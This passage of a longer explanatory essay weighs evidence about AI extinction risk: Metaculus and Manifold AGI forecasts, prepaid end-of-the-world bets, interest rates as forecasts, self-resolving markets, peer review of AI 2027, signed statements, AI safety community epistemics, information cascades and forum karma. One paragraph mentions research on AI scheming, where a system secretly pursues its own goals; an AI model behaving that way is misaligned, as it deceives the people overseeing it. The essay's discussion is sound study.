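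Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has stricter criteria. Longterm Wiki lists its four tests: passing a much harder Turing test, assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, averaging 90% on the MMLU exam questions with at least 75% in every subject, and solving 90% of a set of programming problems on the first attempt. An AI that could do all the world's office work would fail if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the model.

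The dates in brackets enclose the middle half of the combined forecast.

| Forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 to June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027 to December 2041) |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) |
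| Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) |

The median forecast for weakly general AI moved 14 months later between August 2025 and June 2026, then more than nine months earlier by October. The median forecast for general AI moved 27 months earlier between June and October 2026. These figures may already be out of date, since many people reconsidered their forecasts in November after a METR report, as Zvi describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

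The October forecast for weakly general AI puts a quarter of its probability before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some users may not have updated old answers. Others may think that an existing system meets the conditions but nobody has run the tests, which include playing an Atari game. In that case, part of the forecast is about when someone will run them.

Forecasts depend on which statistic a site reports and how a question is settled. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the second Metaculus question word for word. In April 2026 its expected date was 2036, about three years later than the Metaculus median in June 2026. Manifold reports an average, which a small chance of a very late date can raise a lot, while Metaculus reports a median. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a handful of traders gave a 76% chance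 that the system that settles the Metaculus question won't deserve the name AGI. Its creator will settle the market based on whether he feels comfortable calling that system AGI.

AI systems have begun to beat people at forecasting, and in September 2026 one won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, for the first time. Anyone can now put a question to Metaculus's Autocast tool, and Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes using it to ask whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. But developers improve AI forecasters by hiding recent information from them, rerunning them on past events and correcting their mistakes, which they can't do for human extinction because it has never happened. The systems' skill may also not carry over to conditional ("if") questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research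 Institute tested this about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### Paying the pessimist in advance

A "yes" contract on human extinction isn't worth buying, whatever interest it pays, because the buyer wouldn't be alive to collect. Metaculus users who correctly predicted extinction wouldn't be alive to receive their points either, which may lower forecasts such as the 1% chance they gave in October 2026 that humans would be extinct five years after AGI.

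Prices in extinction markets also depend on the markets' rules. A 2024 copy of Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists two play-money markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity by 2030, one at 7% and the other at 12%. The market at 12% cancels all trades in 2027, so unless a trader sells before then, a bet on survival can't win and a bet on extinction can't lose. The five-point difference therefore probably has more to do with this rule than with the risk from AI.

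In Caplan's solution, "The optimist prepays the pessimist." *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* sets out the terms of such a bet, which the two men agreed in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky gets some benefit from the money even if he is right about the world ending, and Caplan can still collect if it doesn't.

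The terms seem to reveal what Yudkowsky believes. Suppose he spends the $100 immediately, would repay the $200 from later income, and normally discounts the future at 4% a year, so that he values $1.67 in 2030 as much as $1 in 2017. If *s* is his probability that the world survives, he gains when

$$s\times\frac{200}{1.67}<100$$

or when *s* is below about 83%. Accepting the bet would then imply that he saw at least a 17% chance of doom.

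But a bank loan has the same advantage. If Yudkowsky could borrow $100 at 4% above inflation, he would owe $167 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing if the world had ended. The loan is the better deal whatever he thinks about AI. Setting money aside to repay the bet wouldn't help, because he would have to lock away $120 up front to receive $100. Yudkowsky also playfully asked Caplan to announce that he was trying to use Caplan's winning record to save the world. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

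A larger bet drew the same objection. Grilo (2024), in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, describes a bet with Colbourn, an AI safety campaigner. At Colbourn's request, Grilo paid €10,000 in advance to PauseAI, which Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000 plus inflation. One commenter pointed out that Colbourn could do better by borrowing the money and repaying about €15,000. Colbourn replied that he couldn't get a bank loan without a steady income and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year. He also said he made the bet mainly to show publicly how seriously he took the danger.

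For Vasco Grilo, the bet depended mostly on whether Colbourn would pay, because he put the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year. He expected shares to grow by 20% over the same period, so the bet was worth making if he could expect to receive at least 60% of what Colbourn would owe. Other commenters worried that someone who expects to die soon has little reason to keep money for repayment, and one had heard that a contract securing such a bet against a house might not be enforceable.

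Colbourn made a second prepaid bet in 2026, this time with Caplan. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports that Caplan paid Colbourn $250 in exchange for an inflation-adjusted $500 in January 2030. They kept Yudkowsky's two-to-one terms, although the wait had shrunk from thirteen years to less than four. Doubling money requires an annual return of about 5.5% over thirteen years and at least 19% over four, so the odds can hardly be a careful measure of anyone's probability.

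### Interest rates as a forecast of AI

Caplan thinks of his bet with Yudkowsky mainly as a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates will stay below 5.5%. At that rate, he could have doubled his $100 by 2030 without betting. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use real interest rates to infer investors' beliefs about AI. They argue that long-term real rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon, whether those investors thought it would go well or badly.

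If people expect AI to make them much richer, an extra dollar later is worth less to them than a dollar now, so they want to borrow and spend today. If they expect AI to kill them, they have no reason to save. In both cases lenders become scarce and borrowers must pay more. A simple textbook formula for the real interest rate *r* is

$$r=\rho+\delta+\theta g$$

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* the annual chance of extinction, *g* the growth of consumption per person, and *θ* how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With 1% impatience, no extinction risk, 2% growth and *θ* at 1, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected 30% growth, it would be 31%.

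In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. An advantage of using interest rates is that, unlike AI companies' share prices, they don't depend on who will earn the profits. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) points out that beliefs about AI should affect even US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection with it.

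Interest rates provide very little evidence about a 3% risk of extinction by 2100. Spread evenly over 74 years, that risk adds about 0.04 percentage points to the rate, far too little to detect among everything else that moves rates. A 20% risk would add only 0.3 points. A 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add about 7 points, so low rates are evidence that investors don't expect extinction that soon. They are also evidence against a widespread belief in explosive growth. But even if all investors agreed with the XPT's experts about extinction, the effect on the bond market would be undetectable unless they also expected AI to speed up growth.

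Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questions the link between growth and interest rates because economic growth can take different forms. If AI only gives people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar will matter less to them. If it produces something new, such as a treatment that adds fifty healthy years to a life, people may want to save for it, which would push rates down.

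Others doubt that people who expect doom would borrow and spend. Someone who thinks she will probably die may still plan for the future in which she survives, because her savings matter only then. Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years. He takes this as a sign that they don't fully believe their own forecasts, but it could equally mean that expecting extinction doesn't affect borrowing as the formula assumes.

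*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) gives another reason for interest rates to rise. In its model, AI takes over people's work, and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share depends on how wealthy it is when the technology arrives, so households compete to build up wealth beforehand. One-year interest rates in the model rise to between 10% and 16% even before the AI exists. If the model is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI soon, but the result depends on its assumption about who will control the AI.

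Investors may also be wrong about AI. A trader who thinks so can borrow long-dated bonds, sell them and buy them back more cheaply once rates have risen. Unlike an extinction contract, this pays as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be years before any disaster. But she must pay to borrow the bonds in the meantime, and if other investors notice the danger only in the last week before a disaster, she won't profit until then. So the bond market could stay wrong for a long time, even if some traders recognized the mistake.

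### Markets that settle on their own forecasts

Bond prices can't show whether a particular policy would reduce the risk. To test whether a health measure saves lives, an organiser could run one market on deaths if the government adopts the measure and another on deaths if it doesn't, then refund everyone in the market whose condition isn't met. The organiser could still draw the wrong conclusion from accurate prices because, as Srinivasan and colleagues note, a government may adopt the measure only when many people are already dying, so expected deaths could be higher with it even if it works.

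Their self-resolving market could ask about the effect directly, because it never needs an outcome. It would also avoid the lockup and pay people while they are still alive. Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give one of their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a fixed probability. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid according to how much their forecast improved on the one before it, with the final forecast standing in for the truth. If *q* is a trader's forecast, *q*₀ the one before hers and *f* the final one, her payment is proportional to

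$$f\ln\frac{q}{q_0}+(1-f)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}$$

Suppose the market on extinction from AI stands at 3%, and a trader with new evidence moves it to 20%. At $100 per unit, she earns about $22.50 if the final forecast is 20% and loses $13 if it returns to 3%.

The final trader has seen every earlier forecast and has evidence of her own, so she should know more than anyone before her, and her forecast can serve as a proxy for the truth. If an earlier trader believes the probability is 20% and expects everyone else to be honest, she should expect later evidence to leave the forecast unchanged on average, so her best guess at the final forecast is also about 20%. The formula then pays her the most, on average, for reporting 20%.

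She might still try to bluff. If her payment depended on the next forecast, she could announce 50%, let the next trader mistake this for strong evidence, and profit when he followed her. Srinivasan and colleagues prevent this by leaving a gap of several traders between her and the last trader, so that the independent evidence of those in between outweighs her bluff. Nobody knows in advance who will be among the last few. For example, if the market has a 5% chance of ending after each forecast and the last ten traders receive a flat fee, each trader has a 60% chance of being paid by the formula.

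Srinivasan and colleagues' proof that honesty is optimal requires every trader to be rational, indifferent to risk, and to hold the same beliefs as the others before seeing any private evidence. Each possible piece of evidence must lead to a different forecast, so that later traders can work out what earlier ones knew from their forecasts alone. The pieces of evidence must also be independent once the true answer is fixed, and enough informed people must take part. Srinivasan and colleagues say that ordinary prediction markets need nearly the same assumptions. But even when those assumptions fail, an ordinary market still uses the actual outcome to reward whoever was right.

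Most of these conditions look doubtful for AI risk. The XPT's experts and superforecasters disagreed widely at the start and still did at the end. Many specialists have read the same essays and surveys, so a later trader could easily count one piece of evidence several times.

Self-resolving markets could also settle on a number because everyone expects it. If all the traders have read the XPT's report and assume the market will finish at 3%, a trader who repeats 3% earns nothing, and one who moves it to 20% because she believes that figure expects to lose $13. Srinivasan and colleagues designed the formula so that traders who all repeat the same number earn nothing, which removes the reward for copying. But this doesn't help a trader who knows better unless she can persuade the others, and within the market she can do that only through the number she enters.

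Simpler schemes that reward people for agreeing have the same weakness. Lehmann describes an early game in which two players saw the same picture and earned points if their labels matched. A player who recognised an Iberian lynx would do better to write just "lynx", because her partner probably wouldn't know the species. Reciprocal scoring reduces this problem by using team medians, and the self-resolving market reduces it further because the final trader has at least seen the unusual answer.

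Experiments haven't settled whether that is enough. Srinivasan and colleagues describe the evidence on related schemes as limited and mixed. In a 2018 study that Lehmann reviews, people predicted the box office takings of Australian films and earned more the closer they came to the group's median. They did better than random guessing, but much worse than they did on other questions where the researchers paid them for matching the real outcome. The two sets of questions may have differed in difficulty, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from the payment rule.

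## Weighing peer review and endorsement

Most readers can't check the equations behind *AI 2027* or the physics in a collider's safety report, so they rely on others to judge whether the work is sound. Journals, invited reviewers, online critics and famous signatories all offer such judgments, but they check very different things.

A journal editor sends a submitted paper to a few specialists, usually without telling the author who they are. The specialists look for faults in the method and reasoning, the author revises the paper, and the editor decides whether the changes are good enough. Acceptance doesn't show that the specialists agree with the author's conclusion, and they seldom have time to rerun the code.

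Open Philanthropy invited reviewers to comment on Carlsmith's report under their own names. Readers can consider each reviewer's expertise and interests, and see where the reviewers disagree. Carlsmith's reviewers differed so widely about the risk that nobody could cite them as a group in support of his 5% estimate. But whoever commissions the reviews also picks the reviewers, and may pick people who already take the subject seriously.

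Once a work is online, anyone can examine any part of it for as long as they like. For example, titotal read the code behind *AI 2027*, which few journal reviewers would have done. But nobody has to look, so a lack of public criticism may mean only that no capable critic was interested. Someone who signs a statement may have checked nothing but its wording.

### Would a journal have caught the errors in *AI 2027*?

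*AI 2027* said that more than a hundred people had commented on drafts. The published model still contained a curve that reached infinity, which titotal pointed out in June 2025. If 100 readers had each had an independent 5% chance of noticing the problem, the chance of all of them missing it would have been 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Probably few of them worked through the mathematics, though someone may have raised the problem without persuading the authors. The number of readers is therefore weak evidence unless we know what they read.

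The economist Tyler Cowen had argued for years that warnings about AI needed traditional peer review and formal modelling. In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), he said that titotal's critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts had vindicated him. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this absurd in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. He argued that peer review had taken place in public and worked, because the forecasters had published their model, a capable stranger had found its faults, and the forecasters had begun to fix them. He thought traditional review was completely broken for this kind of research.

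One reply to Mowshowitz defended journals because their reviewers read a paper before the public does. Many visitors to the *AI 2027* website will never see titotal's critique, but they saw long technical appendices and could reasonably assume that somebody had checked them. The reply also pointed out that authors don't have to choose between journal review and public criticism, because critics can still examine a paper after a journal accepts it, and some journals publish the reviewers' reports.

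Journal reviewers would probably have caught some of the errors and missed others. A reviewer who asked for the curve's equation would probably have seen the infinity, and a careful one might also have run the model backwards, as titotal did. The unused RE-Bench curve would have been harder to catch, because titotal found it by reading the code. Reviewers would probably never have seen the misleading graph, which the project shared separately. So Cowen is probably right that good reviewers would have improved the model.

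Journal review also takes time. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025) criticised the assumptions behind existential risk from AI, and its journal took 97 days to accept it. The same wait would have delayed *AI 2027* from April 2025 to July, when some of its predictions for mid-2025 were already due. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The same article reports that reviewing in computer science is hard, unpaid and obligatory, and that some overworked academics now hand it to ChatGPT.

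Another weakness of public review is that it goes mainly to work that is already popular. titotal had been happy to ignore *AI 2027* and wait for its predictions to fail, but wrote a critique after it kept spreading and a video about it drew millions of views. An obscure forecast with the same faults would probably have received no critique. Forecasts without a published model also escape this kind of scrutiny. Mowshowitz notes that most claims about AI's future would hardly survive it, because the people making them would soon have to admit that they made the numbers up.

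Public critics may want to change a work's reputation as well as correct it. Mowshowitz objected to the word "bad" in titotal's title. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, defended the word because titotal was trying to tell a wide audience that the model didn't deserve its prestige. Mowshowitz also hinted that titotal might have an agenda, based on the titles of his other posts. None of this affects the complaint about infinity, which anyone can check with a calculator. A critic's motives matter more when readers have to trust his judgement, such as when he calls an argument weak or an assumption implausible.

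### What signatures add

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement on AI risk. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

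The statement gives no argument or probability, so the signatures can't support one. An expert who put the risk at 3% or 30% could sincerely have signed it. Many of the XPT's superforecasters presumably could have too, since they favoured spending on AI risk despite their low estimates. The signatures are still strong evidence that some serious AI researchers worry about extinction, and an outsider who had believed none did should give the arguments more attention.

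The number of signatures on a letter is hard to interpret because readers don't know how many people declined to sign. A letter with 300 signatures has wide support if the organisers approached 400 researchers, but not if they approached 30,000. Surveys of AI researchers have low response rates, but their organisers report how many people they asked and record the answers of those who disagree.

Executives' signatures are ambiguous for another reason. A company head who says her product might kill everyone seems to be speaking against her own interest, which would normally make her more believable. But she could also be safety-washing, which Transformer describes as warning of catastrophe and then presenting one's own company as the responsible developer that must build the technology first. Her signature would be better evidence if the statement committed her company to a sacrifice, such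 as halting a project.

When a signed statement is a single sentence, readers can tell what the signatories agreed to, though it may be very little. A longer statement can include reasons and specific demands, but readers then can't be sure which parts each signatory accepts.

### A study of the AI safety community

People in AI safety often review, fund and recruit one another. In 2022, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study how this community produces and spreads its ideas, and they published their results in 2024 as *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. Ahmed says in the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they started from the FTX Future Fund, the grant-maker behind the essay contest that Bates entered. The fund's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange later collapsed.

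Ahmed and her colleagues analysed four of the community's activities: AI forecasting, safety research, prize competitions, and online community-building through forums and career advice. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the far future had merged into a single epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. The activities reinforce one another. A student might read about extinction on a forum, take the community's career advice, join an AI company and then use research from the same forum in her work. As members move into companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas gain influence beyond the community.

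On the podcast, Ahmed adds that members shared a reading list that included Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They published research online without peer review and quickly built on one another's work. They also set up their own philanthropies, think tanks and polling organisations, whose statistics reached journalists and policymakers.

This explains how a belief could spread without good evidence, but it doesn't show whether the belief is false, because a community can also spread a true belief through career advice and prizes. Ahmed goes further on the podcast and says that established institutions quickly fell for "hype", but supporting that judgement requires examining the arguments themselves.

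Her study also deserves some caution because it appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists seem to limit what mainstream computer science publications can print. Editors with that view may have been sympathetic to a critique of a community funded by technology billionaires, just as a funder worried about AI risk may be sympathetic to a report on it.

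When someone shared the abstract on a forum that many AI safety researchers use, it drew few comments, mostly about its dense paragraphs and the difficulty of finding its main point. Other evidence suggests that shared methods haven't produced a single view. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and 2024, found more disagreement than outsiders might expect. The interviewer asked the experts not to defer to others' views, which probably helped reveal the disagreement.

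Disagreement can still damage personal and professional relationships. Two early-career researchers wrote that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over disputes about their paper criticising the methods of existential risk studies, including whether it would put off funders. In an article criticising the field's insularity, Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on transformative AI. Transformer also discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.

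### Ten papers without an independent check

The engineer Keivan Navaie thinks formal rules could reduce the field's reliance on trust and reputation. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), he began by checking ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals and behaviour compatible with human values. None cited an outside test of its central claim, whether a replication by another team, an audit, or an attempt to make the system fail.

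With no positive cases among *n* papers, the upper end of the 95% interval he used is

$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{1.96^2}{10+1.96^2}\approx 27.8\%$$

so he concludes that independent verification can't be common in alignment research. The interval allows only for chance in the choice of papers. It doesn't allow for a biased choice or for mistakes in reading them, and Navaie scored all ten by himself. He calls the results indicative and plans a study of at least 30 papers with two people scoring each. If they also found no positive cases in 30, the upper limit would fall to about 11%.

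His measure also misses replications that other teams carry out after a paper appears, since the paper can hardly cite them, and a larger sample won't fix this. Some of the ten papers may have had such later checks. The pilot has no comparison group, so it can't show that alignment researchers verify less than other AI researchers do. Its most favourable result was that nine of the ten papers discussed their limitations in some detail.

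Reviewers can miss errors, as Navaie's own paper shows. He thanks an editor and anonymous reviewers for detailed comments. But he writes that scores for independent verification in a second audit, of eight papers, were near zero in every group, while his table gives averages of 0.75 or 1 out of 2 in three of the four groups. A score of 1 requires only strong checks by the original team, so outside checks may still have been rare. The bibliography also gives the wrong first names for two of Ahmed's collaborators, whom Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists as Klaudia Jaźwińska and Amy Winecoff.

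Navaie proposes a code of eight principles. Researchers would publish their plans and materials, report failures and conflicts of interest, match the strength of each claim to its evidence, and obtain independent verification. They would also preserve their data and code, invite attempts to break their results, keep a list of uncertainties, and state which decisions the work can support. If something is too dangerous to publish, a committee with an outside member would record why and set a date or condition for reconsidering.

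The requirements are stricter for claims with greater consequences. Someone exploring an early idea need only label it as conjecture, list her uncertainties and declare her interests. A claim used to justify a policy would have to meet all eight principles. This would be awkward for a work like *AI 2027*, since its authors can't control whether a politician later relies on it. To keep researchers from complying only superficially, Navaie would choose some important claims by lottery for independent testing. He suggests that funders set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims.

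Nobody has shown that papers that follow the code are more reliable. Navaie acknowledges this and proposes trials to find out. Independent verification also means less for a forecast of extinction than for an experiment. A second team can check Carlsmith's multiplication or rerun the software behind *AI 2027*, but it can't yet test a prediction about the next 75 years.

### When agreement adds no information

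Even many honest endorsements may provide very little evidence. In an information cascade, people copy earlier judgements and ignore their own evidence, so later agreement adds no information. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person has private evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. They announce their verdicts in turn, and each hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them.

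The first two people follow their own evidence. There is a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance that both are right and a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that both are wrong. If they agree, the third person should copy them even if her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after her is in the same position. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. The chance that the wrong view eventually wins is therefore

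$$\frac{0.16}{0.16+0.36}\approx 31\%$$

If 101 people had instead written down their verdicts privately and taken a majority vote, the majority would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. In the cascade, a hundred people who agree are no more reliable than the first two who agreed, and an observer who counts them as a hundred independent judgements will be far too confident. This can happen even when everyone is sensible and honest, because each person who copies is more likely to be right than if she had followed her own evidence.

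Real debates about AI differ from this model because people publish their reasons as well as their conclusions. Readers who know only Carlsmith's 5% estimate can just copy it or ignore it, but studying his premises lets them disagree with the third one. The repeated 5% in the list of earlier estimates given to the XPT's participants could reflect copying or a shared liking for round numbers. The XPT had everyone forecast alone at first, which guards against cascades among the participants but not against copying from such a list.

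### Which arguments people find and repeat

A group can agree too much because of who joins it, as well as through copying. Suppose that 1,000 people read the argument that AI poses an extinction risk, and 100 find it convincing. Half of those 100 take jobs in AI safety, while only 1% of the other 900 do. The field then has 50 believers and 9 doubters, so about 85% of specialists surveyed would agree with an argument that convinced 10% of its readers. Every field that people join out of conviction has this problem. The 10% may still be right, since they may have understood the argument best, but the 85% agreement adds little evidence beyond the fact that they found it convincing.

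The number of arguments on each side of a question depends on how many people are looking for them. If 90 people search for ways that AI could kill everyone and 10 search for reasons why it couldn't, and each finds one decent argument a year, published arguments for the danger will outnumber those against it by nine to one, whatever the truth is. Counting arguments is therefore misleading, and readers do better to examine how well the strongest argument on each side holds up against criticism from people who wanted to refute it.

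Evidence of danger may be missing from the published record because a company held it back or nobody there looked for it. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that there was "a much, much lower bar" for publishing claims about AI's benefits than for discussing its downsides. Another former employee said that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish.

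The article also cites researchers who compare recent work on AI scheming, where a system secretly pursues its own goals, with the ape-language research of fifty years ago. They warn that a close-knit group worried about such behaviour may be too ready to see it in ambiguous results. They want stricter experiments because they take the risk seriously.

### When to defer to specialists

Despite these problems, an outsider who ignores specialists has to rely on her own judgement, which may be worse. Suppose that a specialist is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and the outsider is right 60% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, the specialist is right with probability

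$$\frac{0.8\times0.4}{0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6}\approx 73\%$$

so the outsider should usually give way. Specialists have also heard objections that seem new to her, and may have good answers to them. The outsider's opinion is subject to selection too, because she has met only the arguments that her newspapers and friends repeat.

A specialist can also stop a cascade. Suppose her evidence is right 80% of the time and she knows that everyone after the first two people copied. If her evidence conflicts with the crowd's verdict, she should trust her evidence, because she would be right in about 64% of such conflicts. Communities that punish dissent lose this correction from the people best placed to provide it.

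The case for deferring to specialists depends on the 80% figure, and nobody has measured the equivalent for extinction. The early results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) don't provide it, and in those results experts did no better overall than superforecasters. A hundred specialists who share the same evidence and mistakes may be little better than one.

Specialists are also experts on only part of the question. Machine learning researchers can say a good deal about whether developers could detect power-seeking in tests, which bears on Carlsmith's third premise, but they have no special knowledge of how governments would respond to a trillion-dollar AI disaster, which bears on his fifth. An outsider can therefore defer to different people on different premises, and give more weight to a specialist's judgement on the premise she has studied than to her estimate of the total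 risk.

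## Using votes, rankings and other reputation scores

An outsider looking for specialists to trust on one of Carlsmith's premises will often end up on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum). Every post and user there has a score called karma. These scores look like a measure of quality, and they strongly affect which arguments people see.

### How karma works

LessWrong asks users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. The votes on a post add up to its karma, and a user's karma is the total for everything they have written. Users with more karma cast heavier votes. They can also choose between a normal vote, which takes one click, and a strong vote, for which they hold the button down. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* gives the weights, and EA Forum's *Vote strength* lists the same ones. These are some of the steps:

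| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

Suppose that someone posts an argument that the risk of extinction from AI is far below 3%. Twenty users with about 100 karma each give it a normal upvote, and three users with about 10,000 karma each give it a strong downvote. The score is

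$$20\times 1-3\times 9=-7$$

although 87% of the voters liked the post. Readers can see the score and the number of votes, but these don't reveal what happened. Eight normal upvotes and fifteen normal downvotes from the same kind of ordinary user would also give −7 from 23 votes. If the twenty supporters had used strong votes, the score would have been +33, so the result also depends on who bothers to hold the button down.

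LessWrong weights votes so that users who have earned the community's trust have more influence than new arrivals. In the discussion under *Vote strength*, one user recalls that the weighting was also meant to stop sudden waves of newcomers from swamping the site's culture. A critic argues in *Revisiting the karma system* that the users with the most karma tend to be the most active and committed, so their shared beliefs would get extra attention even if all votes were equal. Weighting multiplies this effect. Popular users could in principle keep increasing one another's influence, but the scale limits this, because someone with 10,000 karma must earn another 90,000 to add four points to her strong vote.

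LessWrong orders its front page by a formula that balances a post's karma against its age, so posts with more upvotes stay near the top for longer. An author with 2,000 karma can delete comments on their own front-page posts and ban users from commenting on them. A post without critical comments may therefore have had some removed or its critics banned, which readers can check in the site's public log of deletions and bans. Moderators also promote about three posts a week, which they email to more than 30,000 subscribers.

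The AI Alignment Forum had 50 to 100 members in 2021, according to its *Welcome & FAQ!*. Only members could post without review or promote other people's work from LessWrong. A moderator explains in *How does one get invited to the alignment forum* that members' votes also count towards a separate Alignment Forum score, which keeps the general public's votes out of a technical ranking. But candidates usually became members only after several existing members were excited by their work, so a researcher who thought the whole field was mistaken would have found it hard to join.

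### Separating agreement from quality

An upvote can mean "this is well argued", "I agree" or "I like the author". To separate the first two, LessWrong introduced a second vote on comments in 2022, and EA Forum adopted it that September. Users can now upvote a comment for being worth reading and also mark that they disagree with it. The agreement vote doesn't affect the author's karma or the order of comments.

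*Overall karma vs agreement karma* compared the two scores on the EA Forum in the feature's first year and found that they still tend to rise together. This could happen because people upvote what they already believe, or because good comments change readers' minds. A commenter suggested that comments with more readers collect more votes of both kinds. Another reader noticed that the comments with the highest agreement scores were all defences against criticism, mostly criticism of the movement's leaders. That pattern could reflect a bias towards familiar conclusions, but most of these comments came from heated controversies that drew unusual crowds. Agreement votes are weighted too, so a score of 30 doesn't mean that 30 people agreed.

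High karma with low agreement is more informative, because shared opinions can't easily explain the upvotes. One EA Forum user asked for a way to search for such comments so he could find good arguments that were new to him. However, when the EA Forum adopted agreement voting, it applied only to comments, and people usually make their main arguments about extinction risk in posts.

A post can have high karma without anyone having checked its reasoning. One EA Forum user looked at 20 randomly chosen high-karma posts and estimated that about 30% of such posts (range 10% to 50%) had significant problems in their reasoning. This was one person's judgement of a small sample, but even at 10%, readers would need to check posts themselves.

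Karma also depends on how many people feel able to judge a subject. If 1,000 people read a post about a quarrel within the movement and 5% upvoted it, it would get 50 votes, while a technical post upvoted by 30% of its 100 readers would get only 30. Lizka and Ben, who worked on the EA Forum, thought that posts about the community got too much karma. They considered moving these posts to a separate tab and renaming the "Top" ranking to make clearer what karma measures. The forum's staff had also begun promoting good posts that readers had overlooked, perhaps because they had a boring title or were published at a bad time of day.

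### Do early votes sway later ones?

Timing matters more if later voters follow earlier ones. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* (2013), a randomised experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit, where users rated one another's comments. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers randomly chose which comments received a fake upvote, a fake downvote or neither, so any later difference between the groups had to come from the fake vote and not from the quality of the writing.

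A fake upvote made a further upvote 32% more likely. If 50 in every 1,000 readers would normally have upvoted a comment, about 66 would do so after a fake upvote. The effect accumulated, and these comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. Fake downvotes had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected them.

The fuller abstract in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias* attributes the result to both changed opinions and higher turnout. Both kinds of fake vote led more people to vote, and people on this site tended to vote up. The effect also varied with the topic and with whether readers saw the opinions of friends or enemies. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the outcome as path dependence, meaning that a comment's final rating depends partly on the order in which votes arrived.

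The experiment is strong evidence about that site, but the effect could be larger or smaller on a forum for specialists. It could be larger on LessWrong, where the first vote on a post may be worth nine points instead of one, and a higher score keeps the post in front of more readers. But some users deliberately vote to counter earlier votes. In the comments on LessWrong's *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), one user says he often votes to bring a comment to the score he thinks it deserves. He might strong-downvote a comment he likes if it has 18 points and he thinks it deserves 10. Enough voters like him would cancel the effect of an early upvote.

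The experiment measured only votes, so it can't show that a comment's popularity led anyone to believe it, as happens in an information cascade. If an effect of the same size occurred on LessWrong, a post with 100 karma might be no better than one with 80, but the effect couldn't explain the gap between 20 and 200.

### Judging posts again a year later

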